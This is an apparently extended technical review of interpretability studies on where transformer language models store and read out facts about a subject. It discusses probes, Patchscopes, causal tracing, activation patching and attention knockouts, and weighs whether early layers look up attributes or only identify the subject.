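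In GPT-J, faithfulness was above 60 per cent for almost half of the 47 relations. Faithfulness was similar when the state came from a prompt containing only the subject, so these attributes don't depend on the question. For the relation "plays the sport of", the formula worked from layer 7 to layer 17 of 28, a decoding plateau of about ten layers, and then faithfulness fell sharply. This plateau is from a single relation, but faithfulness for other relations also rose up to some layer and then fell.

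If the formula gives Angela Merkel's native language, her state probably already contained "German", in a form shared with other German speakers. The alternative is that her state contained only "this is Angela Merkel" and $W$, which comes from the later layers, supplied the language. A later MLP could have a component that responds only to Merkel, but a small change to the states of eight other people wouldn't activate it, so it should hardly show up in a $W$ averaged over those people. This favours early lookup over identity for the relations with high faithfulness, although a name's spelling can hint at a native language.

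Hernandez and colleagues also applied the formula to the subject's starting vector, before any layer had processed it, and the formula did much worse. They attribute the difference to enrichment. But when a name has several tokens, the starting vector at the last token represents only that token, so the improvement could also come from combining the name's tokens.

Linear methods failed most clearly on the relation between a company and its CEO. None got above 6 per cent, although GPT-J correctly names the CEOs of dozens of companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer. A simpler explanation, from the identity account, is that the state identifies the company and later layers supply the person.

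The fall after layer 17 is harder to interpret. Hernandez and colleagues suspect a "mode switch", in which information for predicting the next word replaces information about the subject in the state at the name. As evidence, they report that faithfulness kept improving in the later layers when the answer came straight after the name, as in "LeBron James basketball".

The formula's accuracy could also fall because attention has already copied the sport to the final position. After that, nothing later depends on the subject's state, so $W$ shrinks towards zero and the formula gives every athlete nearly the same answer, even if "basketball" is still in the vector. The "LeBron James basketball" prompts can't rule this out, because there the name's last token is also the final position. Its state becomes the output, so the formula should improve in the last layers whatever happens to the subject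 information. Trained probes don't rely on later layers, and the accuracy of Gurnee and Tegmark's probes levelled off where the sport curve collapses. They used other models and other facts, but their result makes it less likely that late layers erase all attributes.

### Patchscopes

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to decode its own hidden states. The method takes the state at a subject from one run and inserts it at the placeholder x in another prompt, such as "The largest city in x". The model continues the prompt, and the experimenter checks whether the generated text contains the right answer. This needs no training and isn't limited to a fixed set of answers, but it assumes that the model can use the inserted vector in its new context.

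As Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out, the layers above the insertion can add information. If the inserted vector only identifies the United States, those layers may still produce "New York City". A correct answer therefore doesn't show whether the vector already contained the fact or only identified the subject.

On twelve relations in GPT-J, Patchscopes did significantly better than a trained probe on six and comparably on five. For company CEOs, its accuracy averaged 48 per cent, against 5 per cent for the probe. The probe was at a serious disadvantage there because it can choose only among answers from its training data, and nearly every company has a different CEO. The scoring of Patchscopes was also lenient, since the answer could appear anywhere in 20 tokens and insertion had to work at only one layer. Even so, the model could clearly get from the company's state to the CEO where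 no linear formula could. Patchscopes outperformed the probe in the early layers and did worse mostly in the late ones. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also attribute the weaker late-layer results to a shift towards predicting the next token.

They then asked Vicuna 13B to describe the subject of an inserted state. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", the model described a country in the United Kingdom when given the states from layers 1 and 2, a royal title when given those from layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself when given the one from layer 6. Across 400 popular and obscure subjects, the model's descriptions matched Wikipedia's increasingly well for about five layers, then slowly less well up to layer 10, the last one tested. The decline may be an artefact, because when the state is inserted at a higher layer, the original placeholder remains in the layers below, and later tokens can still attend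 to it.

The quick rise shows that the model can identify the subject early, but not that the state contains the facts in the description, because the remaining layers could have supplied them.

### Whether the name survives

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* found that the hidden state at the last token of a subject's name loses information about the tokens that make up the name. The researchers trained probes on 428,000 tokens of ordinary text to recover the current token and the three before it, then applied them to the subjects of 5,063 prompts that Llama-2-7B completes correctly. At the last subject token, the probes' accuracy collapsed in the early layers for both the current token and the preceding ones. It did not collapse at earlier tokens of the same names. The effect also appeared in Llama 3 8B and at the ends of ordinary multi-token words such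 as "northeastern".

These probes learned from all sorts of tokens, so a collapse could mean that the name has changed form rather than disappeared. Morand and colleagues found evidence for this in other models. They inserted the state at a name's last token into the model, together with one trained vector that prompts it to write out the name. With no other input, Phi-2 reproduced 64 per cent of names exactly from its middle-layer states. It reproduced only 9 per cent of random three-token sequences, so this is not a general ability to recover earlier tokens. A name's frequency in training text mattered more than its length in tokens.

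This looks like recall, in which the state identifies the subject and the model then generates a memorised name, much as it would produce any other fact about that subject. Hochman and colleagues recovered full names far less often in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, so the recovery rate must depend heavily on the model or the decoder.

When Morand and colleagues also gave Phi-2 the original sentence, it reproduced 93 per cent of names from the state at layer 20 of 32. They conclude that the last token's state doesn't generally store the whole name. But with the sentence available, the state nearly always identifies the right words to copy, so the names missed without the sentence don't show that it fails to identify those subjects. The 64 per cent reached without the sentence is also a lower bound, because "New York City" counts as wrong when the text had "NYC". Copying alone doesn't explain the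 93 per cent, since random sequences reached only 19 per cent with the sentence available. These results fit the idea that the state is like an index entry that picks out a subject without spelling its name.

### Why a flat curve does not show an unchanged vector

The curves rise and flatten at different depths, depending on what the decoder looks for.

| Study | What the decoder looks for | Rise | Flat or best | Fall |
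|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and Tegmark | Places and dates | First half of the layers | Second half | None described |
| Hernandez and colleagues | An athlete's sport, GPT-J | Up to layer 7 | Layers 7 to 17 | After layer 17 |
| Ghandeharioun and colleagues | A description of the subject, Vicuna | First 5 layers | Around layer 5 | Slow, up to layer 10 |
| *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* | The tokens of the name | None | None | Early layers |
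| Morand and colleagues | The whole name, rebuilt | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |

Even a perfectly flat stretch is compatible with a vector that keeps turning. Suppose one layer rotates every subject's state by the same rotation $R$. A probe with weights $w$ read the old states through $w \cdot h$. A new probe with weights $Rw$ reads the new states equally well, because

$$(Rw) \cdot (Rh) = w \cdot h$$

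If the experimenter trains a new probe at each layer, its weights adjust to any rotation of the hidden states, so decoding accuracy stays flat across layers even if every vector has turned by 90 degrees.

A better test is to train a probe at one layer and apply it, unchanged, at another. If the layers in between add a total of $u$ to the state, the probe's score changes by $w \cdot u$. Accuracy stays high only if those updates leave most of the probe's predictions unchanged. For Merkel, this would mean training a native-language probe on other people's states at layer 10 and applying it to her state at layer 20.

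Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, used this design on an eight-layer transformer trained to solve Sudoku. Their 243 probes detect whether a given digit is already in a given row, column or box. Probes trained at layers 1 to 3 failed at every later layer, but those trained at layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly throughout the middle layers. The model therefore encodes the board in the same way from layer 4 onward.

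When Kniazev and Fijalkow applied their probes at later steps of the same puzzle, accuracy fell towards zero because the cut-off between "yes" and "no" had shifted as the board filled up. The directions still separated present from absent digits perfectly. Growing norms could make a probe fail in the same way when it is moved from layer 10 to layer 20, so a comparison between layers should rescale the states or use a score that ignores the cut-off.

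Success shows only that the part of the vector the probe reads has kept its direction; everything else may have changed. For storage, this is arguably more useful than a high cosine similarity, because it concerns the attribute itself. However, Sudoku boards are very different from facts about people, and the studies of subjects above mostly fitted a new decoder at each layer.

### Attributes that are readable but not used

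A probe can find information that the model does not use in its answer. Hernandez and colleagues stated a falsehood twice in a prompt to GPT-J, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked for the capital. On 11,891 such prompts, the model's top answer was correct only 2 per cent of the time. The linear formula, applied to the last mention of the subject ("England" in this example), gave the true answer in 54 per cent of cases.

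To test whether a direction in the subject's state affects the output, an experimenter has to change the state along it. Hernandez and colleagues inverted their formula to find the change that should produce a different answer. Adding this change to Miles Davis's state can make GPT-J write that he plays the guitar. At the best layer for each relation, such edits worked 81 per cent of the time on average, so these directions do affect the output.

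The edits stopped working at lower layers than the readout did. Hernandez and colleagues explain that, by that point, later tokens already carry information about the original subject from lower layers. An attribute can therefore stay readable in the subject's state at layers where the answer no longer depends on that state, so the extent of a decoding plateau doesn't show where the model uses it.

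### Late readability at the final position

The logit lens is the simplest way to read a prediction partway through the network. It applies the model's output matrix $W_U$ to an intermediate state as if that state came from the last layer:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h)$$

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The method assumes that the state already uses the format of the output, which is most plausible near the top of the network. A variant, the tuned lens, first applies a trained linear map, $Ah + b$, to correct for differences in format. Both are better suited to the final position than to the subject, where they mostly give the word that the model expects next. (Geva and colleagues' count of subject-related words also relies on projecting states onto the vocabulary.)

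Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared methods of reading the next token from intermediate states in four models, on ordinary text. All the methods did poorly in the first ten layers. From layer 10 on, inserting the state into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token beat both lenses, by up to 98 per cent in layers 18 to 22. The logit lens can therefore detect a prediction at too late a layer, because the state may contain the information before it is in the format used for output.

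In factual recall, the delay also arises because information about the subject has to reach the final position first. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, for instance, the capital overtakes the country at the final position only at layer 10. If attention copies "German" from "Merkel" to "is" at layer 20, no decoder at "is" can find it earlier, even if it has been in the state at "Merkel" since layer 5. A late rise at the final position is therefore equally compatible with an early plateau at the subject and with later layers looking up the answer after the subject information arrives.

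## Restoring the subject's state after corrupting the prompt

A decoder can find "German" in the state at "Merkel" even if the model never uses it there. Causal tracing, the method behind the mid-layer account, tests whether the model uses the information in a state. The best-known results, from GPT-2 XL, show where in the network restoring a state can recover the answer, but not which weights store the fact.

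### Three runs of one prompt

Meng and colleagues explain the method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". The model processes the prompt three times.

1. The clean run is an ordinary one. The experimenter saves every hidden state and records the probability of "Seattle", $P[o]$.
2. For the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the starting vectors of "The Space Needle". The noise spreads through the layers, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to $P_*[o]$.
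3. The restoration run begins with the same noisy vectors. At one token $i$ and one layer $\ell$, the experimenter overwrites the state with the one saved from the clean run, then lets the model finish without further interference.

The indirect effect of a state is the probability that restoring it brings back:

$$\mathrm{IE}(i,\ell) = P_{*,\,i,\ell}[o] - P_*[o]$$

The first term on the right is the probability of the answer in the restoration run. The total effect, $P[o] - P_*[o]$, is how much the noise lowers the answer's probability. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives the fraction of this drop that restoring one state recovers.

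A large indirect effect means that restoring the state is enough to recover the answer, given how the later layers process it. That later processing causes most of the difficulty in interpreting the results.

### The early site in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues used 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Adding noise to the subject lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent, a total effect of 18.6 points by their calculation. Some probability presumably survives because "in downtown" still suggests a city. Restoring the state at the last subject token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of that effect. They call this region the early site. Restoring states at the final position near the top of the network also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the prediction is computed from there.

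To separate the effects of MLPs and attention, they restored only the MLP output or the attention output of a layer instead of the whole state. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, which they took as a sign that the decisive information builds up over several layers, so they restored ten consecutive outputs at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, with the best window centred on layer 17, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the final position, most of all around layer 32.

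Sometimes the decisive token is an earlier part of the subject, not its last token. For the maker of Windows Media Player, restoring the state at "Windows" recovered the answer, but restoring the states at the last words of the name did not. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive state was at "Mitsubishi". Traces of GPT-J and GPT-NeoX looked much like those of GPT-2 XL, except that attention in the first layers had a larger effect at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues suggest that these models have to combine the words of the name within a layer or two because they have fewer layers, but say that attention weights may also store more of the facts in these models.

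### Why restoration works over many layers

A restored state doesn't stay at its own layer. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, the subject's state at any later layer $k$ is

$$h^{(k)} = h_{clean}^{(\ell)} + \sum_{j=\ell+1}^{k}\left(a^{(j)} + m^{(j)}\right)$$

so the clean state remains part of the sum all the way up. The attention outputs $a$ and MLP outputs $m$ that join it come from layers that now have a largely clean state to work on.

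Suppose an experimenter restores the state at "Merkel" after layer 10 of 32, and the handoff happens around layer 20. The answer returns even if the restored state only identifies her, because the MLPs of layers 11 to 20 can look up her language as in an ordinary run. Restoration should therefore work at any layer between the point where the state identifies the subject and the handoff, regardless of which layer's weights supply the fact.

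The lower limit depends on how many tokens the subject's name has. Restoring "Merkel" at the bottom of the network leaves "Angela" corrupted, and attention then mixes that noise into the restored state. The effect therefore starts low and rises as the saved state includes more of the full name. With a one-token subject such as "France", restoring the starting vector undoes the corruption, so the indirect effect equals the total effect before any layer has retrieved any information. At the upper limit, restoration comes too late because the heads that carry the subject's information to the final position have already read corrupted states in the layers below.

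These two limits can produce a mid-layer peak on their own. If a 48-layer model gathered names over layers 1 to 12, with each layer contributing equally, and attention read the result over layers 20 to 36, the indirect effect would climb until layer 12, stay level until layer 20 and then decline. Names and relations differ, so an average over 1,000 facts would blur this into a hump peaking around layer 16, even if layers 12 to 20 added nothing useful.

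Restoring the subject's state keeps everything that layers 12 to 20 add to it, so a flat stretch in such a curve is not a geometric, decoding or functional plateau.

### Severing the MLPs

A further experiment by Meng and colleagues answers part of this objection. They restored a clean state as before, but held the outputs of the later MLPs at that token to their values from the corrupted run, a method that *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) calls "severed causal tracing". States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. Severing attention made no comparable difference. This suggests that the lowest-layer states did not yet contain all the information about the subject needed for the answer.

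Restoring the lowest states brings back the answer only if MLPs at the subject then process them, so the residual stream doesn't simply carry a finished state up from the bottom. Restoring a state in the higher layers brings back the answer even though every later MLP update at that token is wrong, which gives some support to a functional plateau. But attention still updates the state, so this is a more limited test than freezing it.

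The experiment doesn't show what the MLPs contribute. They may have to merge the pieces of Merkel's name into one person before the model can add her language, and severing them prevents both steps. The experiment also can't show which layers do the work, because it disables all the later MLPs at that token together. The point where the effect recovers marks only roughly where the MLPs have finished their necessary work. Hochman and colleagues describe the exact computations inside this stage as under-explored and propose bypassing layers selectively to find them.

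Severing the MLPs also adds wrong updates to the restored state, because it replaces each later $m^{(j)}$ in the sum above with an output computed for a noisy subject. A state restored after layer 5 of GPT-2 XL picks up more of these updates before the handoff than one restored after layer 15, so it would tend to lose more of its effect even if it were already complete. The comparison with attention only partly controls for this. In an ordinary restoration run, attention at the last subject token already reads corrupted states from the rest of the name, so holding its outputs at their corrupted values changes less. Freezing avoids this problem because it discards later updates without adding wrong ones.

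Restoring a window of MLP outputs puts back what particular layers wrote instead of the running total. The result is better evidence about which layers write usable information than about which layer holds the only copy, because an MLP can also repeat what it receives. If the clean state already contains "Seattle" by layer 10, the MLP of layer 17 may write "Seattle" again, much as Csordás and colleagues found later layers strengthening features that were already present. Restoring that output would then bring back the answer, although the weights that first supplied it are in earlier layers.

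### Windows, noise and the choice of score

Restoring layers in windows affects the results. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the MLP experiment on GPT-2 XL and found that restoring a window of layers together gave a higher peak than summing the effects of restoring each layer alone. The peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, respectively. Restoring single layers produced only a fairly weak peak at layer 15.

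Zhang and Nanda give two possible reasons for the larger effect. Restoring a window of layers may block corrupted information from passing through them, which inflates the effect. Or several layers may together do something that none of them can do alone, in which case the larger effect is real but comes from the layers jointly. They recommend trying single layers before windows.

Restoring a window of layers together also widens peaks in the plot. If only the MLP of layer 17 mattered, every ten-layer window that included it would show an effect, and the plot would have a flat top ten layers wide. A broad band in a windowed trace could therefore come from one active layer or from many.

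The form of corruption matters at least as much. An experimenter can swap the subject for a similar one instead of adding noise, changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". When Zhang and Nanda did this with 145 pairs of prompts, the peak around layer 16 no longer stood out. Across window sizes, the peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with swapping.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that adding noise gives the model vectors unlike those in its training, which disrupts its normal workings. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small has to repeat one of two names. In clean prompts, the relevant attention heads directed 0.58 of their attention to the correct name, but with noise they split it almost evenly between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Swapping names instead of adding noise kept the usual pattern, with the names exchanged. Zhang and Nanda do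 not call the noise results illusory, and for some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J they found the stronger concentration with swaps.

Noise also destroys more information than swapping the subject does. If the Colosseum replaces the Eiffel Tower, the prompt still names a landmark in a European capital, so restoring the Eiffel Tower's state only has to supply what distinguishes the two. After noise, it also has to restore the type of subject. Part of the higher peak with noise may therefore reflect this general information rather than the fact being asked about.

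Even the importance of the last subject token depends on the metric. Zhang and Nanda compared probability with the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right answer and a chosen wrong one. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping the subject, the total MLP effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. When they used noise instead, the ratio was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect on the second metric. Probability compresses small effects when the answer is unlikely and magnifies those that push it towards the top, which can make one position appear responsible for most of the recovery.

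### Recalled facts and lucky guesses

The choice of prompts has a similar influence. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned where she was born, or because her name sounds Swedish. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* traces these cases separately. For exact recall, the researchers kept correct answers about subjects popular on Wikipedia if the answer recurred across at least five paraphrases and no obvious cue gave it away. For heuristics, they invented people, about whom the model can't have memorised anything. They classed answers as guesses if they were of the right type but weren't consistent across paraphrases.

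Only exact recall produced the mid-layer MLP peak at the last subject token. When the researchers mixed the three kinds of prompt in roughly equal parts for GPT-2 XL, the peak reappeared, although two thirds of those prompts don't produce it on their own. Tracing two Llama 2 models led to the same conclusions. The researchers also checked the 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly in CounterFact, the dataset used for the original traces. The model probably relied on heuristics for 510 of them, and 365 concerned subjects too obscure for it to have memorised the fact.

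The same weakness can appear in newer work. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) adapts tracing to models that send each token through only some of their MLPs, and uses the logit difference as its score. One of its examples is "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", where the first word of the subject is the answer.

The peak disappears when there is nothing to recall, which is good evidence for a link between middle MLPs and memorised facts. It doesn't favour the lookup account over the identity account, though. A model can neither recognise an invented person nor recall that person's birthplace, so the peak should vanish on both accounts. The heuristic prompts are also a mixed group. In some of them the wording alone suggests the answer, as when a model gives London as anyone's birthplace. Corrupting the subject may then remove very little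 for a restored state to recover.

### Other languages and architectures

The early site is common but not universal. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* traced three multilingual models and scored them mainly by logits, because probability overstated the effect of some tokens. EuroLLM and mT5 both had an MLP early site at the last subject token. In mT5, which processes the prompt with a separate encoder, the site spanned all the encoder's layers. XGLM had no such site, even in English, where it answered 1,812 facts correctly. A model can evidently recall facts without showing the peak that the mid-layer account relies on.

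At the final position, MLPs had a strong effect alongside attention in all three models. The paper also cites Sharma and colleagues (2024), who extended the English findings to Mamba, a state-space model. Mamba passes information from token to token in a running state instead of through attention, so the separate roles of MLPs and attention found in GPT-2 XL can't apply to it in the same form.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a similar early site in masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks using the text on both sides. The site was in the early-to-middle layers of all four models traced, and its effect came mainly from MLPs at the last subject token. The peak was weaker than in autoregressive models, which the paper takes to mean that recall is more spread out.

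*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* studies one such model, LLaDA-8B, in more detail. The researchers corrupt the subject by blanking it out, a kind of input the model saw in training. Restoring the subject's states recovers between 0.7 and 0.9 of the lost probability over roughly layers 1 to 24. After that, restoring the state at the blank where the answer goes has the larger effect. In a second model, Dream-7B, recovery from restoring the subject's states peaks around layer 5 and stays raised until about layer 20.

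The early-layer part of this plateau follows almost directly from the method. The researchers corrupted only the subject and then restored all of it, so restoring it at an early layer undoes nearly all the damage. The curve stays high until layer 24, which shows only that the model had not yet copied the necessary information from the subject to the blank.

Restoring windows of ten layers in LLaDA-8B produced two peaks, at layers 0 to 8 and 18 to 25. No single MLP in either range recovered more than about 0.03, and the only individual component with a large effect was the attention of layer 0, at about 0.23. The researchers then restored whole groups of layers, in some runs while holding another group at its corrupted values.

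| Restored at the subject | Whole states | MLP outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 0 to 8 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Layers 18 to 25 | 1.01 | 0.21 |
| Layers 0 to 8, with layers 18 to 25 held corrupted | 0.02 | 0.15 |

Restoring the late states worked just as well when the early ones stayed corrupted. The paper concludes that the early layers retrieve the fact and the late ones carry it onwards. The blocking test can't establish this by itself, because holding the late states at corrupted values erases both what those layers had received and anything they would have looked up themselves. The MLP outputs give stronger evidence. Restoring those of layers 0 to 8 recovers almost everything, while restoring those of layers 18 to 25 recovers only a fifth, as expected if the late MLPs mostly pass on a finished result.

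This is probably the best tracing evidence for early lookup, but layers 9 to 17 ran freely whenever the early layers were restored, so they could have turned the subject's rebuilt identity into the fact. LLaDA-8B also has an advantage over ordinary language models, because its first attention layer mixes the wording of the relation into the subject's state. When the researchers let the subject attend only to the relation in that layer, 84 per cent of the layer's effect remained. The early MLPs can therefore look up the one attribute the prompt asks for. GPT-2 XL can do that only when the relation comes before the name, unlike in "The Space Needle is in downtown".

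## Disabling components that build or read the subject's state

Causal tracing shows which states are enough to restore an answer. Knockouts test which parts of the model are necessary, by disabling one part of an otherwise ordinary run and measuring what is lost. An experimenter can disrupt the building of Merkel's state by zeroing what some layers would have added to it, or disrupt the reading of that state by leaving it unchanged and stopping the final position from attending to it.

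A sublayer knockout removes one of the two outputs, attention or MLP, that each layer adds to the residual stream. If the experimenter zeroes the MLP outputs at the subject in ten consecutive layers, only attention updates the subject's state in those layers.

An attention knockout changes the weights with which a head at the final position $n$ mixes information from the other tokens. The head computes a score $z_{n,i}$ for each token $i$ and turns the scores into weights:

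$$\alpha_{n,i} = \frac{e^{z_{n,i}}}{\sum_k e^{z_{n,k}}}$$

Setting the subject's attention scores to minus infinity makes its attention weights zero, and the other weights grow because the weights must still sum to 1. Information can also get past the block if it reached the final position or another token in lower layers, so experimenters usually block a window of layers.

Sublayer knockouts give evidence about which layers the subject's state depends on, and attention knockouts give evidence about when the model reads that state, but neither directly tests for a plateau.

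### Which layers load the attributes

Geva and colleagues used both knockouts on facts that the models recall correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* appears to have rechecked the same GPT-2 XL prompts, so the averages below probably mix recall with educated guesses.

To measure enrichment, they multiplied the state at the last subject token by the model's output matrix and took the 50 tokens with the highest scores. The attributes rate is the share of these tokens that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs mentioning the subject, leaving out common words and short fragments. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" include "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The rate measures how much vocabulary related to the subject can be read from the state. This vocabulary may not include the answer to the question.

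In both models the rate rose throughout the network to nearly 50 per cent, well above the rate at other positions. The tokens' starting vectors already contain some of this vocabulary. The best single token of a name averaged 19.3 per cent in GPT-2 XL and 28.6 per cent in GPT-J, but averaging a name's starting vectors gave only 4.1 and 11.5 per cent.

By this measure there is no decoding plateau. But the output matrix decodes low layers poorly, so part of the rise may come from attributes changing format. Geva and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole trend, since the rate was still rising in the last few layers, where the method is more reliable. Their examples suggest, though, that an attribute can enter the state many layers before the output matrix reveals it. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens at layer 25 of GPT-2 XL include "Jr", "Sr" and "era", and hockey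 terms appear only in the list for layer 35. For another hockey player, Brett Hull, one component of the layer 4 MLP already promotes "Hockey" and "NHL". If something similar happens for Messier, his sport enters the state long before layer 35.

Geva and colleagues then zeroed the MLP or attention outputs of ten consecutive layers at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL and measured the attributes rate at layer 40. Zeroing early MLP outputs lowered the rate by about 88 per cent on average, while zeroing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30 per cent. GPT-J showed similar trends. They conclude that facts are spread across the early MLPs as well as the middle ones.

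The result shows that enrichment needs the early MLPs, but not that those MLPs contain the attributes. As in Meng and colleagues' severing experiment, the intervention could stop the model from merging the name's tokens as well as from looking up the attributes, so it doesn't show whether the lookup happens in the early or middle layers.

### When the final position reads the subject

Geva and colleagues' attention knockout blocked attention across windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the answer's probability by up to 60 per cent, with the largest losses in the middle to upper layers. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt reduced it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest losses in earlier layers. The final position therefore receives information about the relation at earlier layers than information about the subject, whichever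 comes first in the prompt.

Some of the loss from blocking the subject is unrelated to facts. Blocking the first token of a prompt hurts GPT models whatever that token is, as expected if it serves as the sink token that Shin and colleagues studied. When Geva and colleagues left the first position readable, the largest loss from blocking the subject fell from 60 to 40 per cent but still occurred at about the same layers.

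They also blocked all but one of the subject's tokens. When the last token was left readable, GPT-2 XL usually made the same prediction. When only an earlier token was, the probability of that prediction typically fell by 50 to 100 per cent. This is good evidence that the model reads the name from the last subject token.

The subject's state can affect the answer only until the handoff, but the timing of the handoff doesn't show when that state became ready. If the heads at "is" read "Merkel" at layer 30 of 48, the state might have been sufficient since layer 5, or only since layer 29.

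To find out what information attention brings to the final position, Geva and colleagues multiplied each layer's attention output there by the output matrix. They counted an extraction whenever the highest-scoring token was the model's eventual answer. The table gives the share of prompts with an extraction in at least one layer.

| Source of the extraction | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% |
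| Attention, all subject tokens blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention, last subject token blocked | 37.7% | 41.1% |
| MLPs | 31.3% | 41.0% |

At extraction, the attribute's average rank in the subject's state was about 1,000 out of some 50,000 vocabulary tokens, but it ranked first in the attention output. The heads therefore do more than pass on the state's top-ranked token. This result doesn't show whether they select an attribute already in the state or produce it from the subject's identity.

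In another test, the attention heads read the subject's states from an earlier layer (0, 1, 5, 10 or 20) instead of the current one. This is close to freezing the subject, but the test measured extraction rather than the model's answer. Using early states cut the extraction rate by up to half. Most of the improvement in extraction over the raw embeddings came from the first layer alone.

### Facts in the weights of attention heads

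An attention head has a value matrix, which determines what it takes from a token, and an output matrix, which determines what it writes. Their product, $W_{VO}$, is a fixed map from what the head reads to what it adds elsewhere. With the embedding matrix $E$, whose columns here are the tokens' starting vectors, Geva and colleagues translated this map into a table of token pairs:

$$G = E^{\top} W_{VO}\, E$$

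A high value in the row for "iPod" and the column for "Apple" means that the head promotes "Apple" when it reads the starting vector for "iPod". For each extraction, the researchers checked whether some head had the answer among its top ten outputs for any token of the subject's name. This was true for 30.2 per cent of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. A few heads that extracted answers for many prompts each encoded hundreds of mappings.

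This fits the identity account. If a head in layer 37 uses its own weights to turn "iPod" into "Apple", the subject's state only has to identify the iPod. The state could then become sufficient early and stay so, even though the attribute is stored in a much later layer. The sublayer knockouts can't detect this because they disable components at the subject and measure what is readable there.

But the finding is equally compatible with early lookup. The table $G$ describes how a head responds to raw starting vectors, while in a real run it receives a state that many layers have changed. That state may contain both "iPod" and "Apple", and a head that maps one to the other may also copy "Apple" directly. For the other 60 to 70 per cent of extractions, the test found no such mapping, and a head could simply have copied an attribute that enrichment had supplied. (The test could also miss a mapping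 that works only on the merged representation of a whole name.)

Many of the mappings are also too general to count as facts about one subject. One head links "Sven" to Swedish, Norwegian and Danish, and "stadt" to Germany. For the theologian Philippus van Limborch, the token that leads to "Amsterdam" is "van". Such associations can help predict where someone comes from, but they don't require stored facts about that person.

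### Early MLPs and the sports of athletes

The strongest evidence that attributes enter the subject's state early comes from a narrower case. A group of interpretability researchers studied how Pythia 2.8B, a 32-layer model, retrieves the sports of 1,500 athletes. The prompts had the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and every answer was baseball, basketball or American football.

For two-token names, attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the first name to the position of the surname. The MLPs of layers 2 to 6 then process the combination, after which a linear classifier can read the sport. The researchers could remove the MLP of layer 1 and all attention from layer 2 onward without much loss. The classifier also worked on athletes it was not trained on, so the state must contain something that basketball players share, beyond a separate label for each person. This is evidence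 that the early layers look up the athlete's sport rather than only identifying the athlete.

Accuracy rose gradually across the five MLPs. Disturbing the connections between them broke the lookup, so in this case the fact is distributed over several interdependent layers rather than stored as interchangeable copies. The reduced model leaves out the higher layers, so this result doesn't rule out further copies there.

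The researchers had hoped to explain the lookup neuron by neuron. They found that the neurons that wrote the sport already received inputs specific to the full name, so earlier neurons must have done part of the work of combining "Michael" and "Jordan". The lookup was therefore more complicated than the simplest scheme, in which a neuron responds only when the two names occur together and then writes "basketball".

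They also tested whether the lower MLPs first convert each name into an arbitrary code, which the higher ones then look up. If so, the classifier should not be able to identify the sport while the code is forming. But it improved throughout those layers, which rules out a strict split between forming the code and looking it up, although a weaker version of the idea may still hold.

The difficulty arose partly because 1,500 facts put few constraints on five layers with about 10,000 neurons each. The researchers also suspect a more basic obstacle. Knowing one athlete's sport is almost no help in predicting another's, so a network that memorises such pairs has no general rule to follow, and training has no pressure to produce tidy intermediate steps. The network can spread each fact over many neurons and use each neuron for many facts. Small networks trained on random labels were no easier to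 interpret, even though the researchers knew all the training data.

They recommend treating the early MLPs as a lookup table for multi-token names and studying the vectors it produces. Evidence from a group of layers about where facts are stored can therefore be sound even when nobody can identify the neurons that hold a given fact. The Pythia result still covers only one attribute, an athlete's sport, with three possible values. Sport is one of the best-known facts about an athlete, and a less prominent fact might enter the state later or not at all.

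### Several contributions to one answer

Chughtai and colleagues examined the other end of the process in the same model, with 106 prompts covering ten relations. Because the final scores are roughly a sum, one can calculate how much each head contributes to a word. A head's output is itself a sum over the tokens it attends to. Apart from normalisation, the scores that token $i$ contributes through one head are

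$$\alpha_{n,i}\, W_U W_{OV}\, h_i$$

where $W_{OV}$ is the head's fixed map and $W_U$ the output matrix. Chughtai and colleagues called a head a subject head if, on average, its contribution to the right answer through the subject's tokens was more than ten times that through the relation's tokens. For relation heads the ratio is reversed, and mixed heads lie in between.

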